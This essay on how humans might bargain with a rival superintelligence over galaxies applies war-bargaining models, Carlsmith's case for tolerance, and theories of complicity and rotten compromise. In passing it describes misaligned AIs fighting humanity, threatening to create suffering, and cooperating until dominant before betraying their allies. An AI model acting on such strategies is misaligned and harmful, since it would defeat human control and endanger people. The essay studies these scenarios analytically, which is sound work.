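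Even if both sides agree about everything, they may be unable to trust each other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to, because there is no sheriff to stop them and the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

In the galaxy model, a first-strike advantage has the same effect as overconfidence. Suppose the human side wins 62 percent of the time if it attacks first and 59 percent if the rival does. Each side then needs a better deal to keep it from attacking, and if *c* is 9, no deal is good enough for both. With a paperclip maximizer, the gap between the two win rates would have to exceed 25 points to rule out a deal.

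A deal can also change the balance of power, because ceded galaxies contain a lot of material for weapons. Suppose that once the rival has settled its share, the human side's chance of winning falls to 40 percent, and the rival can then reopen negotiations. It will insist on a share of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A human side that foresees this should still accept peace with a paperclip maximizer, since 0.48 is less than 0.52. But if *c* is 1, it should fight now. Fearon argues that a preventive war like this happens only if the rival is both growing stronger and unable to promise credibly that it won't use its new strength to demand more.

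Superintelligences may be better than states at keeping promises. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton writes that AIs could do this by letting each other inspect copies of themselves, or by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. But Clifton warns that building a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do it could fall behind in a race. A large civilization's willingness to fight might also be so complicated that the only way to learn it is to run computationally demanding simulations of that civilization.

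Partial trust also raises the offer that the rival needs. If the rival thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that the human side will honor the deal, and expects to get nothing otherwise, it needs an offer of 0.32/0.8 = 0.40. That again rules out a deal if *c* is 3.

### When no division is acceptable

So far the rival has cared only about its own share. Such a rival might want to fill its galaxies with suffering, but it doesn't mind if people are happy elsewhere. An AI that maximizes −*V*, like the one in Tomasik's SignFlip, also objects to people being happy elsewhere.

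Suppose *c* is 3 and the rival's values are exactly the reverse of the human side's. War is worth −0.48 to the human side, so it is worth +0.48 to the rival. A share *y* in a deal is worth 4*y* − 1 to the rival, so it insists on at least 0.37, which is also the most the human side would give up. A deal at that share leaves neither side better off than war. Making the war more destructive wouldn't change this, because anything that makes an outcome better for one side makes it equally worse for the other.

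Clifton calls this "pure spite" and thinks it quite unlikely. Milder spite also shrinks the bargaining range. If the rival dislikes each human galaxy a quarter as much as it likes each of its own, its minimum rises from 0.32 to 0.36. A paperclip maximizer with this attitude could still make a deal, because the human maximum is 0.52. If *c* is 3, the range shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01.

If the rival dislikes human galaxies half as much as it likes its own, no division works when *c* is 3. Both sides can still gain by leaving some galaxies empty. If the human side gives up 10 galaxies and the rival gives up 4, the human side loses 10 units of value and avoids 12 units of harm, while the rival loses 4 and avoids harm it considers as bad as losing 5. This kind of trade is impossible if the two sides' values are exactly opposed. Tomasik's case for compromise likewise makes an exception for values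 that are polar opposites.

The human side's principles can also rule out a deal. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness makes up for torture, so *c* is infinite and the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. Someone who holds this view and cares about the expected amount of torture can still cede 0.32, because that leaves expected torture the same as in a war and makes more people happy. But they can't offer any more than that to secure the rival's agreement.

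Someone who refuses any deal that makes torture certain can't offer the rival anything. They would prefer a 40 percent chance that the rival gets 0.8 to a guarantee that it gets 0.32. The average is the same, so this preference can't come from wanting less expected harm. It might come from the thought that signing the deal makes the human side a party to the torture.

History gives some reason to doubt that parties always choose a deal when the standard model implies they should. In that model, a state that knows exactly what its opponent will accept always prefers concessions to war, however large they have to be. Powell thinks this is a bizarre account of 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of what it was dealing with and, as a result, more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote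 that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. But Powell attributes such wars mainly to promises that states can't enforce and to the cost of deterring an enemy indefinitely, not to a moral refusal to make a deal.

The relevant evidence on moral refusal is research on sacred values, which Tomasik mentions. Offering people money to give up something sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may trade it for something else they hold sacred.

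### Destroying resources instead of ceding them

As in the example with 100 galaxies, destroying resources is better than ceding them only if the rival would do harm with them. Destroying a unit instead of ceding it gains *c*, which is zero with a paperclip maximizer and negative with a rival whose galaxies have some value.

A rival is unlikely to accept ruins as its share, so destruction is more useful if it lowers what the rival can expect from fighting. Suppose the human side could wreck half of whatever the rival captured in a war. The rival's minimum would fall from 0.32 to 0.16. If *c* is 3, the human maximum would also fall, from 0.37 to 0.25, because losing the war would be less bad for the human side. The human side's best deal would be worth 1 − 4 × 0.16 = +0.36, up from −0.28.

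This works only if the rival believes that the human side would carry out the wrecking. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a similar problem, in which an AI that wants to make paperclips can buy zinc from humans or steal it. The humans' threat to punish theft is credible only if the theft would harm them more than carrying out the punishment would.

By the same reasoning, a human side that is losing to a maker of suffering has a good reason to wreck what it can, because each wrecked unit prevents *c* of harm. If wrecking a unit costs less than *c*, the threat is credible. A human side that is losing to a paperclip maximizer gains nothing by wrecking galaxies, so even a small cost makes the threat empty, unless it has bound itself in advance to carry it out. A harmful goal therefore weakens the rival's bargaining position in this respect. (The rival could respond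 with threats to create suffering, which would complicate all of this.)

When *c* is above about 2.1, the best ordinary deal is worth less than 0, so the model, taken literally, implies that destroying everything would be better, if that is possible. But the model doesn't count the deaths of everyone now alive, and many people would reject this conclusion even if it did.

### Little to gain besides avoiding war

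In this model, the only advantage of peace is that it avoids destruction, because both sides want as many resources as possible and neither cares which ones it gets. If war destroyed nothing, *d* would be 0 and the bargaining range would have no width, whatever the value of *c*.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make this point more generally in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They argue that groups gain little from trade if they value resources linearly and don't discount what is far away or far in the future. They gain much more if they want different things. For example, people with fairly ordinary values might be happy with a utopia in the Milky Way, while total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Both groups then get nearly everything they want. Humans with ordinary values could make the same arrangement with a paperclip maximizer, but not with an AI whose goal is to create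 suffering, unless they stopped caring about suffering in other galaxies.

Linear values do allow gains from trade if the same resources can serve both sides at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the result a "hybrid good" and give the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy people who value only bliss and people who put wisdom first. Or suppose engineers could build homes out of paperclips, and a galaxy of such homes held 80 percent as many happy people as a normal human galaxy and 80 percent as many paperclips as a normal paperclip galaxy. If the two sides shared the whole universe this way, each would get 0.8, more than either could get from any division in the bargaining range. But if each side wants the most efficient possible arrangement of matter for its own purpose, a good hybrid probably doesn't exist. A hybrid of happiness and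 misery is especially hard to imagine.

Similar values don't necessarily make a deal more valuable. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably each gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other, since nobody can combine worship of the two gods. A near miss that wants to create minds of a slightly different kind from ours might be a difficult trading partner for the same reason. If those minds have good lives, though, *c* is negative and the human side loses less by conceding.

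### How far to trust the numbers

The rival's minimum of 0.32 depends heavily on the assumption that it values resources linearly. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a paperclip-making AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If its values are linear, humans have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. If its utility from wealth *w*, in dollars, is instead 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*), which levels off after a few hundred dollars, it would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance of getting paid.

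A superintelligence might have values of either kind, or be even more willing to gamble than a linear one. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Such an agent would rather have a 50 percent chance of getting all matter than a guaranteed half. With *d* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.6, a rival whose utility is the square of its share accepts no less than 0.51. If its utility is the square root of its share, it accepts as little as 0.13. The gap between these two minimums is larger than the gap between the most humans would give a paperclip maximizer and the most they would give a rival with a *c* of 9.

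The values of *p* and *d* are also guesses. Goldstein applies the bargaining model only to AIs of roughly human power, because a far more powerful AI would no more negotiate with humans than humans negotiate with ants. Mohseni assumes that as an AI becomes more capable, any damage humans can do becomes small compared with what the AI can produce. If the human side had a 1 percent chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 percent of resources, a paperclip maximizer would insist on 98 percent of the universe, and the human side would do better to accept than to fight. A human side with its own superintelligence should be in a stronger position, but how much stronger depends on which superintelligence had the better start.

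Peace may also require a lot of resources. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever takes more resources than trying to eliminate it. If the two sides must use a fraction *g* of all resources to guard their borders, the width of the bargaining range becomes (*d* − *g*)/(1 + *c*). If *g* is greater than *d*, the human side should fight even a paperclip maximizer. But a war between superintelligences could kill a great many people, and the model includes only resources. If those deaths are as bad as losing a further fraction *k* of all resources, they add *k*/(1 + *c*) to the width of the range.

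## Why tolerate a maker of paperclips but not a torturer?

In the bargaining model, the human side cedes resources only because war would destroy some of them and might end in defeat. If the human side were certain to win and war destroyed nothing, the rival's minimum would be 0, and the human side should take every galaxy from a paperclip maximizer as well as from a torturer. Many people would hesitate to take everything from the paperclip maximizer, especially if it had never attacked anyone.

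In *Being nicer than Clippy* ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defends that hesitation. He separates two worries about misaligned AI. One is that it will kill everyone, steal and overthrow governments. The other is that its values will shape the future in place of ours, making the future worth roughly nothing. People tend to treat these as a single worry about AIs with the wrong values, since an AI with the right values would cause neither.

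Ordinary morality has much firmer rules about killing and stealing than about wasting the future. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have to. If you are dying and can reach the hospital only by running over five people on the road, you may not. Five people die and you live in both cases, so the difference must come from what the five were doing. An AI that attacks humanity is like the intruders. (Carlsmith admits that the comparison isn't perfect, because humans would have created this intruder themselves, and without enough care.)

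### Other people's paperclips

To isolate the worry about values, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and backyards. The richer ones own warehouses of them. Few of us would think anyone needs to do anything about this. A liberal society also lets people collect stamps, listen to noise music or watch bad television while drunk.

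Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what other people do with things that are properly theirs. Most theories of what makes the world good lead to such preferences, because they rank whole worlds, including everyone's backyards. A utilitarian could conclude that a different hobby would give the stamp collector more pleasure. The liberal answer is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Chang (2000) quotes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Mill held that society may use power over someone against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason.

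Carlsmith extends this to a whole civilization. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens, whose society has something like factory farming. Carlsmith replaces them with peaceful paperclip makers who never suffer but are rarely happy either. He finds it very plausible that Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't take over the government and convert the paperclip factories to something more fun, even if he has the power to.

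Carlsmith's reason is that we should be nice, which means giving some weight to what other agents want because they want it. Being nice includes helping them when that requires little sacrifice, but not adopting their goals. Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating agents that feel nothing, partly because he doubts that our present concept of consciousness is good enough to decide who deserves respect. A paperclip maximizer may have no feelings, in which case someone who thinks that only conscious beings matter has much less reason to spare it.

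### The limit on tolerance

Carlsmith accepts that people may not torture a child even in their own home, and he expects this limit to arise in a new form once personal computers can run minds that suffer. He also accepts that some atrocities justify crossing a national border. Intervention in these cases usually protects someone inside the home or country from a violation of their own boundaries. An abused child has a claim against the parent that a box of paperclips does not have against its owner, so we can oppose torture everywhere and still leave people free to make paperclips.

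This treats two of the earlier deals differently, although both leave the human side with a total value of 60. If the human side cedes 40 galaxies to a paperclip maximizer, the maximizer may do what it likes there. If it cedes 10 to a rival that does three times as much harm with a galaxy as humans would do good, the human side would be right to stop the rival if it could. This doesn't depend on the size of the disvalue ratio, *c*, so the human side would still have a reason to intervene if *c* were 0.1.

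Carlsmith's argument is about when force would be legitimate. Even if attacking a torturer is legitimate, it can still be a bad idea for a side that would probably lose, or that would suffer terribly if it lost. With the odds used earlier, a deal was still better than war when *c* was 3.

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) depicts a civilization that most readers would want to stop. In its first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew meets aliens who eat their own children. A parent may have a hundred, of whom one survives. The children have full-sized brains, and they talk, protest and scream while the adults eat them. The adults love their children and aren't sadists. The practice began because their ancestors had more offspring than they could feed, and tribes punished any parent who held back from eating them. Their sense of honor and friendship later developed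 from the emotions behind this practice. Their word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" as for "mercy". They could use technology to prevent all births but one, but they choose not to because they see the killing as the central truth of life.

The novelist Peter Watts observes, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, that the human crew in Yudkowsky's story find it surprisingly hard to explain why it is wrong for the aliens to eat their children. The harm principle gives them a simple answer: the children are other people, and the adults are killing them. Carlsmith notes that the humans decide to use force against aliens who eat suffering children, not against aliens who merely spend their own resources on paperclips. The humans also look for ways to save the children while preserving the rest of the aliens' culture, so they object to a particular practice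 and not to every difference in values.

### Should a sadist's wishes count?

The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar line within utilitarianism in his essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour". He defined the social good in terms of people's preferences, and held that the final test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. He allowed for mistakes by counting what people would want if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. A careful, well-informed paperclip lover might still want paperclips, and on his view that preference would count.

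A careful, well-informed sadist might still want to hurt people, but Harsanyi gave no weight to preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice. He therefore excluded the hostile part of the sadist's personality from the moral community, though the sadist remained a member.

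If we counted sadistic preferences, enough sadists could justify torture. Chang discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's reply that such cases are too fantastic to test a moral theory. Hare thought it obvious that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that satisfying the desire would outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang points out that we can imagine more Nazis and fewer victims until the sum favors persecution. Hare believed the necessary ratio would border on fantasy, but an AI that can copy itself might reach it. Suppose a tortured mind suffers a million units, and each copy of a sadistic AI gets a thousandth of a unit of satisfaction from knowing about it. A billion copies would balance the suffering, and a trillion would outweigh it a thousandfold. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has to discount the sadists' satisfaction somehow.

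But excluding some preferences can look arbitrary. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, because he thought counting them was double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting and fails to respect the people who have them. Chang agrees that Dworkin's double-counting argument begs the question, but defends the exclusion on the ground that it makes little sense to help people act on their contempt for others if the point of utilitarianism is to give everyone equal concern.

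Dworkin's rule gives almost the same results as Carlsmith's when applied to galaxies. A human who dislikes the thought of paperclips in a distant galaxy has an external preference, which doesn't count. A human's horror at torture there doesn't count either, but the victims' own desire to avoid torture counts in full. The happy people who might have lived in the paperclip galaxy never exist, so they have no preferences.

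Harsanyi's rule is harder to apply. He noted that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and said that a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward. The baby-eating aliens act out of duty, not malice, so a rule against malicious preferences might not exclude theirs. The same goes for a near miss that fills a galaxy with depressed minds while trying to make them happy. The rule can also exclude too much. Suppose a rival hates humans and covers its planets with insulting statues of us that no human will ever see. Harsanyi would give its malice no weight, but the statues hurt nobody, and a liberal would presumably let it build them. For someone living in a ceded galaxy, whether the rival torments them matters much more than its motive.

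### Whose galaxies are they?

Unlike a backyard, a distant galaxy has no owner. *Being nicer than Clippy* cites an estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are at stake. Carlsmith denies that they are "ours" in any meaningful sense, though he thinks turning nearly all of them into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste. He would compete for them on behalf of joy, beauty and love, but he compares this to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, which is very different from defending a country against invasion. Countries in such a race may try to get there first, but they may not shoot each other's settlers. Carlsmith acknowledges that this sounds like colonialism, and stresses that the land really has to be uninhabited.

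He also gives a more general reason not to use force to prevent waste. The more differences in values we treat as grounds for violence, the more violence there will be, unless everyone ends up with the same values. That uniformity would resemble what a paperclip maximizer would produce.

But if the galaxies aren't ours, they aren't the rival's either. Tolerance can guide what each side may do with its share, but not how large the shares should be. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Tamsin Leake suggests giving each party the influence it would have had if nobody had gained any through murder or other abuses. A paperclip maximizer would then get some paperclips, but fewer than it could make by killing everyone.

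Another commenter, Wei Dai, would rather keep the galaxies for now. Our descendants can always give them away later. But if we cede them and our descendants conclude, after millions of years of philosophy, that this was a moral catastrophe, they may be unable to get them back. Carlsmith replies that the same reasoning would allow a few programmers to keep all the power and decide later whether to share it with the rest of humanity. Dai answers that small groups have a poor record of solving morality on their own, and that leaving people the power they have is different from giving AIs more. The last point is weaker when the rival is already a superintelligence, because it already has power and the human side might have to fight a war to keep its options open.

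### When the paperclip makers take nearly everything

A few garages full of paperclips are easy to tolerate. Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which the paperclip lovers are cleverer, more productive and better organized than everyone else. They never cheat, and their work makes other people richer and healthier. But within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined, and most of the resources of the future will go into paperclips. Carlsmith still thinks this is a very different kind of problem from an attack.

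If the paperclip lovers took 99.9 percent of 20 billion galaxies, everyone else would still have 20 million, or one for every 400 of today's 8 billion people, so nobody alive would have to lack resources. The loss is almost entirely of people who never come to exist, which is why total utilitarians and defenders of the procreation asymmetry disagree so strongly about how much it matters.

Carlsmith stipulates that the paperclip lovers will keep respecting their neighbors once they are dominant. We couldn't be as sure that a superintelligence would. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, points out that few humans cooperate for years and then betray their allies as soon as they can gain from it, because most of us have social instincts and people who lack them tend to be impulsive. An AI could be much more patient. If it had 99.9 percent of the galaxies, it could probably take the rest whenever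 it liked. So even someone with no objection to paperclips has a good reason to limit how much a paperclip maximizer gets.

A commenter called Q Home doubts that a desire for unlimited resources is as innocent as an ordinary hobby. This seems right. A stamp collector's neighbors can ignore the stamps, but someone whose hobby requires all available matter will eventually want what the neighbors planned to use. Q Home also suggests that a series of trades looks like coercion if its outcome is predictable and other people reject it. That standard goes too far, since it would let the majority stop any unpopular group from getting rich.

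Carlsmith doesn't think tolerance is enough for a good future. Everyone could respect property and obey the law while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared, for instance if conscious agents lost everything they owned to more efficient competitors. Some of the agents who care about joy need enough power to keep it going. A deal that left the human side with nothing would not give them that power, even if the superintelligence never hurt anyone.

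### Is the line between harm and waste neutral?

The two sides of a bargain would agree more easily on a rule that favored neither side's values. Carlsmith doesn't claim that his rule is neutral, and says we probably need specifically human values to draw the line. The commenter tailcalled is more pessimistic, arguing that parents override children's wishes when they tell them what to eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated. In tailcalled's view, abuse is different because it does harm, and society decides what counts as harm through messy political fights. If people can get help by showing that someone has crossed a boundary, they will describe whatever they dislike as a boundary violation.

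*Three Worlds Collide* applies the harm principle to humans. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* explains that the crew also encounter a far more powerful species that intends to fundamentally alter humanity. Among other things, this species objects that humans let their children feel pain, which by its standards is torture. The baby-eating aliens have their own standards too. In some of their science fiction, the heroes have to exterminate monsters who don't eat their own children. If the human side claims a right to cross borders to prevent harm, it should expect others with a different idea of harm to claim the same right.

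Humans also disagree about which goals are harmful. In an earlier essay, "An even deeper atheism", Carlsmith observes that classical and negative utilitarians are very similar people, but that with unlimited power a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would prefer to leave it empty. A negative utilitarian might therefore regard an ordinary human galaxy as harmful and a galaxy of paperclips as a clear improvement.

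The line can still be reasonable even if it isn't neutral. We don't have to agree about what makes life worthwhile to notice that the aliens' children scream and argue, while paperclips don't object to anything. Human children cry too, so the powerful species has a point, but most adults don't wish that someone had forcibly removed their capacity for pain. If we judge by what the affected minds would want for themselves, then, the baby-eating is wrong and human childhood is probably acceptable. This test would fail if a rival designed its victims to welcome their suffering, and for those victims we would need another account of what is bad for a mind.

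### The total utilitarian's reply

Total utilitarians can accept every fact in Carlsmith's story about the peaceful paperclip makers and still recommend conquest. If each galaxy could hold 10³⁶ happy people, a war without losses would add all of that happiness. Carlsmith's limit seems perverse to them because it would let the human side invade a galaxy to rescue one tortured mind but not to create 10³⁶ happy ones. A defender of the limit can appeal to the procreation asymmetry. But Carlsmith thinks the loss is catastrophic, so he has to say that preventing some catastrophic losses doesn't justify force, just as saving your own life doesn't justify running over pedestrians.

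He also thinks total utilitarians should worry about where their reasoning leads. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a sufficiently powerful utilitarian who ignored boundaries would have the same reason to take our atoms as to take the paperclip makers' galaxies.

Some utilitarians try to build tolerance into what they maximize. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, argues that people differ in what they find fun, so a society's total utility already includes paperclips for the people who like them and everyone's freedom to do as they please at home. This is a good argument for letting people make paperclips in their garages, but a poor one for letting them use whole galaxies, because the satisfaction of a few paperclip makers then has to compete with the happiness of an enormous number of people.

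Harsanyi had a similar idea about freedom. He noticed that strict utilitarianism would forbid reading a novel whenever the reader could do more good by helping the poor. He therefore gave free personal choice a value of its own, *V*. If the best option has a value of *W*\* and another has a value of *W*\*\*, the other is also permissible as long as

*W*\*\* + *V* ≥ *W*\*.

A modest *V* is enough to permit someone to spend an evening reading a novel. But if taking 10 galaxies from the paperclip makers would gain 10 units of value, the human side could leave them alone only if *V* were at least 10, meaning that freedom of choice was worth at least as much as 10 galaxies full of happy people.

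Harsanyi's rule utilitarianism gives tolerance more support. He thought we should follow the moral rules that would have the best results if everyone knew about them, counting their effects on expectations and incentives. If every civilization knew that stronger ones would seize any galaxy they thought it was wasting, each would have a reason to arm itself, hide or attack first. If each knew instead that stronger civilizations would respect its borders unless it tortured someone, most could do without these measures and use the resources for something else.

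However, Harsanyi applied the same test to exceptions. Suppose the human side could permanently defeat the paperclip makers without losing anything, and no civilization that knew the rule could ever face such a threat itself. An exception here would frighten nobody and would gain 10 galaxies of happy people, so a rule utilitarian who also counts total happiness should presumably allow it. The paperclip makers would then have to hope that the human side cared about satisfying their preferences for its own sake.

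## When does ceding resources amount to complicity?

Someone who cedes galaxies to an agent that creates suffering doesn't torment anybody themselves. If ceding is wrong beyond the value it loses, the most likely reason is that it helps the rival do wrong. Helping with someone else's wrong is complicity, which Lepora and Goodin (2013) analyze in detail in *On Complicity and Compromise*. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book starts from a question that a young soldier asked her after a medical talk in a war-torn country. According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, he asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

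### A formula for complicity

On Lepora and Goodin's account, people are complicit if they make a causal contribution, or a potential one, to a wrong that another agent commits. They must act voluntarily, and they must know that they are contributing to a wrong or be at fault for not knowing. They needn't want the wrong to happen. A robbery gang's lookout and getaway driver are more than complicit, because what they do is part of the robbery. Someone who pardons a robbery long afterwards may be less than complicit, because the pardon can't have helped cause it.

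Complicity comes in degrees. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for the blame as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP).

BF is the badness of the wrong. RF is the helper's responsibility, which is zero if someone forced them or they couldn't have known what they were doing. CF is the size of the contribution, which depends among other things on how necessary it is to the wrong, how close it is in the causal chain, and whether anyone can still reverse it. SP is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery but bears no blame, because their RF is zero.

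If the human side freely cedes 10 galaxies to the rival that does 3 units of harm with each, knowing what will happen there, RF is 1 and BF is 30. SP is 0 because the human side hates what the rival does. If CF is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the blame is 1 × 30 × 0.5 = 15, a number with no unit that is useful only for comparisons. If the same 10 galaxies go to a paperclip maximizer, nothing wrong happens in them, so BF is 0. The first term is then 0 whatever CF is, even if the human side cedes 40 galaxies. In the earlier example, ceding 40 galaxies to the paperclip maximizer and ceding 10 to the harmful rival both left a total value of 60, so the formula distinguishes two deals that total value does not.

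Lepora and Goodin give a similar pair of cases. A scientist builds an essential component of an atomic bomb and sells it to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other drops its bomb on thousands of civilians. Selling to the second government is worse, although the scientist did the same work for both.

Taken literally, the formula's second term could still be positive for a paperclip maximizer if some people on the human side also loved paperclips. But SP is about sharing a wrongdoer's purposes, and wanting paperclips is not wrongful.

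Setting BF to zero assumes that the ceded galaxies contain almost no suffering, that the maximizer won't turn its new resources into weapons and attack somebody else, and that waste isn't a wrong. If each ceded galaxy contains enough miserable workers to give it a value of −0.001, BF for 10 galaxies is 0.01. A total utilitarian who thinks that every agent ought to create as much happiness as possible may say that the maximizer does wrong with every galaxy it takes. BF for 10 galaxies would then be 10, and the human side would be complicit in the waste. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry will answer that an empty galaxy has no victims, so there is no wrong to contribute to.

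### When complicity is the right choice

The formula measures only *pro tanto* blame. As Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, this is different from being to blame all things considered. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity is sometimes right.

One of Lepora and Goodin's main examples is the Rwandan refugee camps. More than two million people fled Rwanda from April 1994 on. The defeated army, which had carried out the genocide, took control of the camps, diverted aid and used the refugees as human shields. The UN's refugee agency had militia leaders compile the lists of who should get food. Aid organizations knew, or should have known, that their supplies strengthened these men. Lepora and Goodin therefore count the organizations as complicit, but still think it was right to provide medical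 help at the height of a cholera epidemic. They think an organization should refuse to help when the harm it contributes to outweighs the good it does directly.

In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and Millum (2011) reach the same verdict about Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort while he saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. They also consider a surgeon whom the authorities ask to amputate a prisoner's limb as punishment. If she refuses, an untrained official will do it in the public square without anesthetic, so the prisoner is better off if she agrees.

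Schindler and the surgeon help the people the wrongdoer is persecuting. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts complicity in cases like these, where the helper can reasonably expect to reduce the wrong the victims would otherwise suffer. (He doubts that doctors can do this in CIA-style torture, because the torturers control the situation too completely.) But the minds a rival torments in a ceded galaxy gain nothing from the deal, and without it they would probably never exist. The deal benefits people in the human galaxies, and perhaps spares other minds that the rival would have created and tormented if it had won a war.

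Lepora and Millum want doctors to find out what a tortured prisoner wants and to follow those wishes. Lepora and Goodin (2016) note that when a patient can't consent, doctors usually ask the family, judge the patient's best interests, or consider what most patients would prefer, but that none of these is an option during torture. Here the victims are minds that don't exist yet, so no one can ask them, and they have no family to ask. But if the rival is going to torment them for as long as they live, it isn't hard to guess what they would prefer. The human side can't plausibly claim to be acting on their behalf, so it has to justify the deal by what it does for others.

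### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Avishai Margalit is stricter about some deals. His lectures *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2005) define a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. By cruelty he means a pattern of behavior that willfully causes pain and distress, and by humiliation he means treating humans as nonhumans. The people who suffer usually have no say in the agreement. Margalit thinks we should often give up some justice for peace, but should avoid rotten compromises "come what may".

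The content of a deal can make it rotten. Margalit's test case is the US Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to return slaves who had escaped. A deal can also be rotten because of the partner. The 1938 Munich agreement transferred a strip of Czechoslovakia to Germany. Margalit imagines that Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the Weimar Republic, had demanded the same territory on behalf of the Germans who lived there. The argument for giving it to him might have been flawed, but the deal would not have been rotten. Munich was rotten because Hitler was trying to destroy the idea of shared humanity, which Margalit considers the basis of morality.

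Some of the Constitution's framers may have sincerely believed that a union would end slavery sooner. Margalit replies that it would have had to do so within about a generation, because nobody should have to spend their whole life as a sacrifice to a better future. He calls this the desert generation test, after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. James Madison instead compared the slaves' prospects under the Constitution with their prospects without it. Margalit allows this kind of comparison only when a rotten compromise is the only way to prevent much worse cruelty and humiliation.

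Margalit's critics think his rule is unclear or too strict. A reviewer in Commonweal asks what it means to "maintain" a cruel regime. If merely negotiating with such a regime helps maintain it by giving it legitimacy, the rule forbids all agreements with cruel regimes, yet Margalit approves of the alliance with Stalin against Hitler. Biggar, in *Compromise*, thinks the rule would wrongly condemn the treaty that ended the Second Boer War in 1902. Britain let the Boer republics decide what rights black Africans would have, because insisting on those rights might have restarted the war. On Biggar's reading, the British hoped to secure the rights later by political means, but most black South Africans couldn't vote in a national election until 1994. That delay seems to me a point in favor of Margalit's time limit.

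### Would a deal with an AI be rotten?

A deal that cedes galaxies to a paperclip maximizer isn't rotten in its content if those galaxies contain no victims. A deal with a superintelligence that would use them to create suffering seems as rotten as a deal could be, though it doesn't quite fit Margalit's definition.

Only humans can suffer humiliation in Margalit's sense. A rival that simulated people in order to torment them would be humiliating them, but one that invented new kinds of minds to torment would not, because it would not be treating any human as nonhuman. This limit is part of Margalit's theory, since his talk *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009) bases morality on belonging to the human species. To extend his rule to everything that can suffer, we would have to forbid cruelty because of what it does to its victims. His own reason for singling out cruelty and humiliation,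 that they attack our shared humanity, doesn't apply to minds that never shared it. A consequentialist who agrees that cruelty is bad for its victims will still want to weigh that harm against other things.

The cruelty must also be willful. A near-miss superintelligence that tries to fill galaxies with happy minds but fills them with depressed ones isn't cruel in this sense. A deal with it might therefore not be rotten, even if the superintelligence caused more misery than a sadistic one would. Lepora and Goodin's formula can account for this misery if we are willing to call a well-meant disaster a wrong.

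It's less clear what makes an AI a rotten partner. A paperclip maximizer gives no weight to human claims, so in one sense it rejects shared humanity as completely as Hitler did. But Margalit's term for Hitler is "radical evil", meaning an active attempt to eradicate morality, and the maximizer doesn't care whether morality exists. SignFlip, the AI that pursues whatever humans consider most terrible, is much closer to what he had in mind. A maximizer that had killed a billion people before the negotiations would be a harder case. The terms of a deal that gave it empty galaxies would be unobjectionable, but the partner would have committed mass murder, though without malice.

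The desert generation test is easier to apply. A permanent deal could let the rival torment minds for billions of years, so such a deal fails by a wide margin. (What counts as a generation is unclear for software, since a simulated mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one would live through 80 years in about 42 minutes.) Margalit objects to making people suffer now to benefit people later. This deal does the reverse, protecting people now and letting future minds suffer, and I doubt he would find that any better.

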